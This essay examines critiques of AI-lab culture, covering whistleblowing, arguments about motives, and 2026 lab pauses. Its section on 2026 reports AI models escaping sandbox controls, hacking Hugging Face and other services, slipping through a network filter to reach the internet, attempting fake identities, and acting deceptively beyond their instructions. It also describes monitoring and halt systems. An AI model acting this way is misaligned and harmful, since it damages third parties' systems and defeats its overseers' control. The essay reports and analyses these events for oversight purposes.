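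Kroll and colleagues are more optimistic. Companies compete hard for AI developers, so leading experts can choose where to work, and some move when they think a firm isn't serious about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products". But someone who has doubts about the whole race to build AGI gains little by moving to another company in it.

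The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreements also forbade people to mention them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed quiet was satisfied or had been silenced. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released most former staff from their promises.

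In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. Vaughan's findings make this gap serious, because if a danger can become normal without anyone breaking a rule, the people who notice it may have no violation to report.

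California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. It bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it would not cover an engineer on another team who warned a newspaper.

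Such a law would have been hard to apply to two resignations in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to let their values govern their actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular dangerous decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had confided their medical fears and personal troubles to the chatbot, and that a business built on advertising would have strong reasons to exploit this.

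Hitzig's account is easier to assess because she objected to a public decision. Sharma's letter supports the idea that people inside a careful lab feel pressure to compromise, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to check. Neither resignation shows how many colleagues had similar doubts and stayed. Speaking out doesn't always require leaving, though. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon while still at Anthropic.

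There is a good case for staying. If only two of the eight people at a meeting care enough to object despite the personal consequences, and both resign, nobody will object at the next meeting. People inside a lab can also test models before release and build safeguards that outsiders can't. Sharma's letter listed research on why models flatter people, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI paused access to the long-running model because of failures that staff noticed. Leaving can also help. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose the exit agreements and free other people to talk.

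Thiokol's engineers stayed at the company. After Boisjoly's memo, Thiokol set up a task force on the seals in August 1985. By October, Boisjoly was complaining that managers weren't supporting it, and another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and he told the rest of the task force. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

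People who stay at a lab to make it safer can also get used to its risks, one release at a time, as the engineers got used to burned rings. They could protect themselves a little by writing down now what would make them object formally and what would make them resign, and giving a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

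## When does a fact about people count against their arguments?

The main objection to all cultural critique is that what caused a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. An engineer who has gotten used to burned O-rings can still be right that the next one will hold. Similarly, showing that lab researchers expect AGI to go well because the belief comforts them doesn't show that it will go badly. But most outsiders can't examine the labs' evidence themselves and have to rely on what researchers tell them, so it matters a good deal why the researchers say it.

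### Lewis's bank balance

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. A town council would commit it by ignoring complaints about a new bus timetable just because they came from property developers. The developers may be greedy and still be right that the last bus leaves too early.

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained about the common habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong, without first showing it, and then explaining how he became so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concludes that he will never need to refute anybody.

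Lewis asked readers to suppose that he has done his accounts and thinks he has a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by checking the arithmetic. Lewis's psychology is irrelevant if the arithmetic is correct, and it may explain a mistake only after the friend has found one. Research on the Challenger accident followed this order. The Presidential Commission showed that the managers had misread the record of past flights, and Diane Vaughan later explained how competent people had come to accept the damage. Richard Ngo complained that Jan Kulveit, in his theory, psychologises opponents before answering them, which reverses this order.

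Lewis's example assumes that the friend can see the accounts. A shopkeeper deciding whether to give Lewis credit probably can't see them, and would be foolish not to ask whether Lewis is usually too hopeful about money.

### The visitors in funny robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski tried both kinds of argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence*. He was arguing against Nick Bostrom's case that an AI could rapidly improve itself until nobody could control it. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking what he called the inside view weighs the visitors' arguments, and after an hour might find them irrefutable. Someone taking the outside view notices the visitors' robes, remote compound and creepy habit of speaking in unison, and decides that they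 are a cult.

Cegłowski had eleven objections of the first kind. For instance, he doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could maximise, and he pointed out that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, couldn't persuade a cat to get into a carrier. He also argued that the AI that worked in 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks had no obvious part that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter.

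Then Cegłowski asked what believing in superintelligence does to people. Someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake will consider AI research more important than malaria or war. Believers also get a God they can build themselves and, by his count, four routes to immortality. He accused some of them of "AI cosplay", or behaving like the machine they imagine. Bostrom had listed six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategising, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thought Silicon Valley's believers were working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. People still recommend the talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) approvingly repeated its description of AI doom as "Religion 2.0".

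MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) went through the talk point by point. MIRI replied, for example, that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there. On the outside view, it pointed out that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It also argued that a clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second clown's claim can be shown to imply 0 = 1. MIRI agreed that an idea's oddness is some evidence against it, but thought this hardly matters once a person has heard good arguments. It listed five of its own beliefs and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any of them. One was that an AI's self-improvement could double its abilities in closer to weeks than years.

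Cegłowski's own opening story supports MIRI here. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They did the calculations without considering anyone's temperament and, as a LessWrong commenter noted, didn't mock the idea.

Events since then have also weakened the case for the outside view. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Researchers now run experiments on whether models deceive people, and OpenAI paused access to a model because of what its staff saw it do. The evidence has changed enormously in ten years, but the believers look much the same, so anyone judging by their appearance would have given the same answer in 2016 and 2026.

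But MIRI's advice helps only people who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and Cegłowski had reason to doubt that he could. In his twenties, he listened to late-night radio about the paranormal while driving home, and sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed one crackpot history after another, even though they contradicted each other.

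Suppose someone like this finds a clever argument convincing 90% of the time when its conclusion is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Being convinced then multiplies the conclusion's odds by only 1.5, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.5%, so the person is right to keep thinking about the robes. A better judge might find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false, which would raise the same 1% to 34%. The LessWrong commenter thought that people who can't evaluate arguments probably shouldn't have an opinion on AI risk. But these people still vote for governments that regulate AI, so they need some way to decide whom to believe.

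Part of the Idle Words talk was about who should have power, rather than whether claims about AI are true. Cegłowski thought that people who confidently reach preposterous conclusions by long abstract reasoning "are the wrong people to be running a culture". Facts about those people are the right evidence for that claim, which could be true even if AI is extremely dangerous. MIRI replied that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by the temperament of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who helped start the atomic bomb project. MIRI is right about the budget, but his temperament would matter a great deal in deciding whether to give him sole control of a bomb.

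### What an insider's word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from a new model is high, and an insider says it is low. Suppose also that insiders say this 95% of the time when the risk is low and 10% of the time when it is high.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, the risk is high for 200, and insiders call 20 of those safe. The risk is low for the other 800, and insiders call 760 of those safe. Insiders therefore call 780 models safe, and the risk is high for 20 of them. So when insiders call a model safe, the chance that its risk is high falls from 20% to about 3%.

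Now suppose that friendships, shares and the fear of an awkward silence make insiders say the risk is low 70% of the time even when it is high. They still vouch for 760 of the safe models, but also for 140 of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model they vouch for is dangerous therefore falls only to about 16% (140 out of 900).

The pressure on lab staff to sound calm removes most of the reassurance, but it can't raise the outsider's estimate above the original 20%. Even if insiders would say the same thing whatever the risk, the outsider would only return to 20%. A critic who shows that this pressure exists has given outsiders a reason to discount the calm, but needs other evidence to show that the models are dangerous.

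A warning from inside the same lab counts for much more than a reassurance. If insiders either warn people or reassure them, and they warn 30% of the time when the risk is high and 5% of the time when it is low, one warning raises the chance that the risk is high from 20% to 60%. This is a reason to take Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger seriously, although both could have other motives too. A person who resigns in public, for example, may enjoy the attention.

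It also matters whether insiders make up their own minds. Ten reassurances from insiders who are each under pressure but judge independently would lower the chance to about 1%. If all ten got their opinion from the same friends, their reassurances would be worth little more than one, and the chance would stay near 16%. An outsider who hears the same confident forecast from researchers at every lab needs to know how far those researchers are a uniparty, with opinions that come from the same circle.

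This arithmetic is unnecessary when outsiders can check the claim. If the insider publishes a test that anyone can run, and other people get the same result, it no longer matters who owns shares. But readers still have to trust the lab about what it leaves out. It could run 20 tests and publish only the five with the most comforting results, and outsiders could replicate all five without learning about the other 15.

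Long arguments are also a mixture, because a reader who can't check every step takes some on the arguer's word. In the dispute over pivotal acts, one side held that people may distrust a chain of reasoning without finding the faulty step. It is reasonable to ask how trustworthy the arguer is about the steps taken on trust, but less reasonable once somebody has checked them.

### The critics' motives

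Critics have motives too. A nonprofit that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to keep warning of one, and some people like being the one who saw it coming. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a critic would warn people 95% of the time if it were high and 10% of the time if it were low. The critic's warning should then raise the reader's estimate to 70%. If the critic would warn people 60% of the time even when the risk was low, the warning should raise it only to 28%. That is still an increase, so calling someone a doomer is not evidence that AI is safe.

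The LessWrong reader who wondered whether the pessimists were themselves "possessed" quoted a remark, attributed to John von Neumann, that people sometimes confess a sin to take credit for it. An engineer who says "my work may end the world" is also saying that the work is important. Another reader thought that if well-meaning people were about to cause a disaster, they might be the pessimists, who would cause it by stopping AI progress. That could be right, depending on how much good AI would do and how dangerous it is, but the pessimists' fervour isn't evidence about either.

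The first reader also asked whether the product people in the silent meetings in "The Possessed Machines" might have been right, since nothing bad had come of the deployments as far as the reader knew. This is a better question than the one about possession, because it concerns what happened rather than who is speaking. But a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was good, just as the shuttle's safe flights didn't show that its seals were sound. And nobody can look up what happened after these meetings, because the author doesn't say which lab held them.

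### Who wrote "The Possessed Machines"?

Nobody has verified that the anonymous author worked at a lab, and the way the essay was published made some readers suspicious. A notice at the foot of the page says that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rewrote a handwritten original sentence by sentence to conceal the author's style. The notice first appeared on 24 January 2026, after readers had remarked that the prose sounded like AI.

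*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* doubts that explanation, because the chapter titles and the stories in the interlude also read like a model's work. It counts 31 uses of "genuine" or "genuinely" in about 17,000 words. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, estimated that 67.5% of the text was AI-generated. That figure doesn't help much, since a human essay that Claude had rewritten would also score high. The same critic suggested that a better test would be to have Claude rewrite other texts sentence by sentence and see how much they sound like "The Possessed Machines".

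Eight chapters are missing. The numbering jumps from 18 to 21, from 23 to 27 and from 28 to 31, and there is no chapter 33. One reader guessed that the author had cut chapters that would have identified them, but a writer or a model that lost count would leave the same gaps. The page invites readers to write to "the editors" but doesn't say who they are. The dates are also a little odd. The author claims to have left the lab in early 2024 and spent the following months reading Dostoevsky and writing, but the essay came out almost two years later. It may just have been finished long before it was published.

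A more serious problem is that the essay contains no fact that only an insider would know. The critic, who had never worked at a lab, already believed most of what the author reports seeing there. This doesn't show that the author is lying, because a real insider in hiding would also leave out anything that could identify them. But an outsider could have written much the same text, so it is weak evidence of what happens inside a lab. The author could fix this by showing proof of employment to a journalist who would confirm it and keep the name secret.

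The essay's appearance may also have helped it. One commenter thought many readers had given it extra leeway because its Garamond type and small capitals made the website look respectable. Another replied that good design shows that somebody has invested in the writing, as publishing a book used to, but conceded that people can fake it. A third was willing to bet that an AI model had designed the site by imitating well-known sites about AI. Readers who trusted the essay because of its typeface were committing the genetic fallacy in the essay's favor.

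The essay's central diagnosis, that many key decision-makers are "damaged", depends most heavily on who the author is, because only someone who knew these people could hope to tell numbness from composure. The accounts of silent meetings and of trapped doubters at every lab also rest on the author's word. So does the account of friendships between rival companies, although other people with experience of the labs have confirmed the general picture there. Readers can judge the interpretation of *Demons*, the attack on pivotal acts and the warning about following an argument too far without knowing who wrote them.

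### What a novel can show

The essay also asks readers to learn about AI from *Demons*, a novel published in the 1870s. The essay's author concedes that literature can't supply policies, predict the future or settle empirical questions, but argues that it can "reshape perception". On this view, a novel can serve as "training data for moral intuition", and a reader who has been through the ruin of the novel's town may recognise the early signs of similar ruin elsewhere.

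Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against generalising from fictional evidence. People who bring *The Terminator* into a discussion of AI, he argued, are treating a storyteller's inventions as historical cases. Even those who know the film is made up tend to start from it and adjust, when they should be asking what else could happen. The comparison with training data strengthens his point, because a model trained on invented examples learns whatever their inventor believed. Dostoevsky thought radical ideas were ruining Russia and he needed a plot, so he had no reason to write about the many discussion circles whose members lost interest and left.

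*Demons* draws partly on real events, including the murder of Ivan Ivanov and Dostoevsky's own youth in a radical circle. The murder is evidence that a small group of idealists can kill one of its members, and it would be equally good evidence if Dostoevsky had never written the book. Kirillov's suicide is fictional, so it can't show where unchecked reasoning leads. The Zizians are a much better example because they acted on their theory.

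A novel can still suggest what to study, although the evidence has to come from real meetings. The schoolboy at the name-day party votes as his hostess does, so a researcher might check whether people at launch meetings change their votes after seeing how a senior colleague votes.

Cegłowski proposed better science fiction as a remedy for AI cosplay. He recommended the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and, he thought, understood the limits of utopian thinking. MIRI replied with a passage from Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that two rival powers will build bigger and bigger strategy machines until no parliament can safely refuse the machines' requests. MIRI added that Lem wouldn't necessarily have agreed with it.

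## Did the events of 2026 bear the critics out?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a model that did badly in safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody at a lab will ever stop anything. Other events gave the critics more support. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready, and outside reviewers found serious weaknesses in its safety reporting.

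Few critics made forecasts, so testing their claims means turning them into predictions that could have failed. Anyone who does this after the events may be tempted to pick predictions that suit the outcome. These four at least follow fairly directly from "The Possessed Machines", which came out in January, before any of the events.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
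| No lab will halt work for safety | A lab stops training or a launch without being forced to | Wrong |
| Labs will differ in style and agree in substance | Labs in similar trouble make opposite decisions | Wrong about pausing, right about continuing to build |
| Leaders won't question their own right to decide | Leaders give outsiders the power to overrule them | Wrong about their words, right so far about their actions |
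| Safety work has less influence inside than labs claim outside | Outsiders with access find the public account accurate | Partly right about Anthropic, unclear for OpenAI |

### Halting for safety

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

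OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using internet tools, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

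The pause delayed Astra only briefly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing the model in early September. That was less than four weeks after the company decided that it might be that dangerous. OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

A broader pause followed the same month. On 20 September, a model in training was meant to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model couldn't get onto the live internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to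 Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Reuters story about the restart, carried by The Jakarta Post as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), is dated 24 October, so outsiders may not have known for three weeks whether the pause was still on.

During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

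So the prediction failed. Both pauses fit a weaker version, that labs stop only after an accident, but OpenAI found GPT-6.1's deception in its own tests before the model reached the public, and it had delayed the first Astra because of what that model might be able to do. The critics' claims about how long labs will stop hold up better. OpenAI decided for itself when to start again, and it released another model in the family, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

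OpenAI also changed who bears the burden of proof. If its monitoring identifies a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that there was a danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though this helps only if somebody is willing to give the order.

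OpenAI halted work again within five weeks of announcing the 30-minute rule. This counts against the essay's idea that the people in charge are too damaged to care, and better fits the explanation that blames bad meetings. It doesn't rule out momentum as the explanation, because OpenAI could still weaken the rule if it falls behind.

Anthropic has already weakened its own rule, though openly. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Lab researchers gave Jasmine Sun much the same reason for staying in the race. The argument may be correct, and OpenAI's 11 days don't test it, because a less careful company would probably need months to pull ahead.

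### Style and substance

Anthropic and OpenAI acted differently in the crisis of August 2026, though labs that share one culture should act much alike in a crisis, however different they sound. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause the following Tuesday. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. Anthropic answered that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

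Anthropic was having trouble with its models too. Some had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after the company accidentally gave them internet access during tests. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of this activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, while two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had done more damage at Hugging Face, but the companies' positions were similar enough that their different decisions count against the idea of a single culture.

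Both companies kept developing more capable models. All the frontier companies adopted the milder word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier.

By the end of the year they were arguing about what to measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity to measure progress, which was an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

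Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a four-word sentence one word at a time, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

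Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous.

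This is a serious technical disagreement, but neither man proposed to stop building. How well the prediction held up depends on which disagreements count as substantive. The labs disagreed about whether to pause after a breach, which matters to anyone whose systems a model might attack next, but they agreed on whether companies like theirs should be building superhuman AI at all.

Critics could avoid this ambiguity by choosing the questions beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety rules on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. A critic who believes in a uniparty could predict how close the labs' scores will be the next time they are assessed. But the scores would cover only what companies promise, and in August the labs differed in what they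 did.

### The right to decide

According to "The Possessed Machines", people in the industry assume that their abilities qualify them to make decisions for humanity, but rarely say so. Altman and Brockman publicly said something close to the opposite, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control of the future, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In September, Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

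But OpenAI has talked like this for years. In 2023 it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. More than three years later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Elsewhere, OpenAI has promised to push for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. A government could take up that offer, but the company will make the decision until one does.

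A stricter test is whether anyone outside a lab can overrule it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, no outsider has a vote on the safeguards for a dangerous model. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI has called for governments to impose security requirements on developers and for public institutions to evaluate models before release. Frontier companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors, though an auditor who finds a launch reckless may only be able to report it, not stop it. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the absence of laws it has asked for, but it doesn't need a law to sign a contract letting an independent evaluator block its launches. Signing one would be much better evidence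 of humility than publishing another essay about democracy.

### Safety work, inside and out

A company's public documents make its safety work look orderly. If the critics are right, outsiders who look inside the company should find that work less orderly than the documents suggest. The evaluator METR was able to look inside Anthropic.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

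In November METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. The two reviews are more worrying together than separately. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, it may not stay low as they improve, and they were improving faster than the report had indicated.

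METR's close ties to the labs would normally give it a reason to be gentle, so its criticism carries some weight. But Anthropic looks bad here partly because it gave METR access. A lab that refused access would give outsiders nothing to compare with its public claims, so critics should count a refusal against the lab.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the commitment the company had dropped in February. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories work on AI safety and others want AI to advance faster, so they can't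 all have been calling for Anthropic to slow down, but they could agree that its actions didn't match its words. Their signatures show how widespread that opinion is, but METR's reviews are much better evidence of what happens inside the company.

The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. The company admitted in August that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

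On the other hand, OpenAI says that its staff can't use a model like GPT-6 Astra internally until it has passed an alignment evaluation. The testers who had misgivings about GPT-4o in 2025 had no comparable power to hold a model back. Shelving GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence of influence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. METR's findings about Anthropic don't show how often similar test results fail to change a decision at OpenAI.

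### Was it culture?

Even where the critics described the labs' actions correctly, they may have misjudged the motives. If competition were all that mattered, OpenAI wouldn't have paused when Anthropic said it didn't need to. Competition does help explain why the pauses were short, and why OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. A pause may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed, because OpenAI was short of computing power and may have been glad to train less for a while. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the shortage had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This was in September, while Altman was discussing a joint pause with his staff.

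Law and investors are poor explanations for the split in August, because they put similar pressure on both companies. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its safety practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for AI, but Anthropic also has to deal with those rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might dislike another hacking incident even more than a delayed product.

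Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its August measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, but each pause came soon after a model gained access it shouldn't have had. Anthropic had incidents too, though. Either they were too mild to need a pause, or the two companies judge incidents differently, and that difference would be at least partly cultural.

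The industry's culture may also have encouraged caution, the effect critics least expect. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. On 6 September, two weeks before the second breach, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported. If the beliefs of a few influential people matter as much as Sun thinks, they can lead a lab to stop a training run as well as to start one.

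But it is easy to explain events by culture after they happen. Someone who knew only the two companies' reputations would have expected Anthropic to pause first. When it didn't, a critic could say that people who think of themselves as careful feel less need to stop. That may be true, but the same critic could have credited a pause at Anthropic to its careful culture, so this kind of explanation couldn't have been used to predict which company would pause first.

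Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self is more informative. In April 2025 it released an update that some of its testers thought felt slightly off, and 17 months later it shelved a model because it was deceptive. OpenAI had strong rivals throughout, so competition alone can't explain the change. But the models had become more dangerous, and deception is a more serious fault than the 2025 update's flattery, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture either.

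*The Possessed Machines* describes an even earlier period, roughly 2021 to 2024, so nothing OpenAI did in 2026 can disprove its account of meetings in those years. Its author's claim to have worked at a lab then is unverified. But if the account is accurate, at least one lab changed a good deal in about two years. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that the core problem is damage to the people in charge, because a better monitoring system rarely restores people's moral feelings.

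An investigator with access to several labs could separate the explanations much better. The press, investors and regulators mostly influence a company through incidents they know about. If a lab had paused after eight of its last ten public incidents but only one of ten equally serious private ones, that would point to outside pressure. If it had paused after eight of ten in both groups, its own rules or culture would be the better explanation. To check that the two groups were equally serious, the investigator could remove the companies' names from the reports and ask engineers from other industries to rate how serious each incident was.

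To tell the effect of rules from the effect of culture, the investigator would need cases where the rules allowed a launch but people objected anyway. If objections often led to a delay at one lab and almost never at another with similar rules, culture would be a good explanation. A record of each lab's position in the race would also help, because if competition drives these decisions, a company should be more willing to pause when it is comfortably ahead.

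## Have such critiques ever changed a technical field?

Cultural critics have changed technical fields, but usually only after a disaster, and some of the changes didn't last. The critics of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s had no disaster to point to, and they persuaded few of their colleagues. Diane Vaughan had much more influence at NASA, but only after it lost a second shuttle.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

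In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. It troubled him that people confided in it so readily. He said his secretary once asked him to leave the room while she used it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that there are things computers shouldn't do even if they can, including psychotherapy, and he attacked AI researchers who disagreed.

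John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, circulated a hostile review. In a draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He also linked the book to the New Left and to academic politics at MIT, neither of which was relevant to whether computers should treat patients. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) compared this to how people had once used "pinko". He wrote that his main point was that no single view of the world, whether scientific, religious or political, is enough to understand it.

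Two days later, McCarthy (1976) conceded some points in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He agreed to drop the sentence about the New Left unless he could put it more clearly. He also withdrew his claim that science is the main source of knowledge, since people know who their own children are without it. But he feared that outsiders were trying to gain a veto over research and that Weizenbaum was helping them. Weizenbaum had called some projects obscene, and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding one. The question was fair, because a student choosing a thesis needs a more definite rule than whether a project disgusts someone else.

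Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed less about computer therapists than their exchange suggested. Weizenbaum thought a computer therapist would encourage patients to see themselves as objects. McCarthy considered the work premature and knew of no such program he would support. He offered to debate the ethics of one, assuming it would first go through medicine's usual tests for effectiveness and side effects. Weizenbaum is unlikely to have thought those tests sufficient, but he might have accepted them as a minimum. But they spent much of the exchange on politics, tone and each other's motives.

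Some insiders took Weizenbaum's critique seriously. A researcher at MIT's AI laboratory attended a small seminar with him and sent McCarthy notes titled *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976). The notes discuss the book's good points, which the researcher felt were obscured by "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations."

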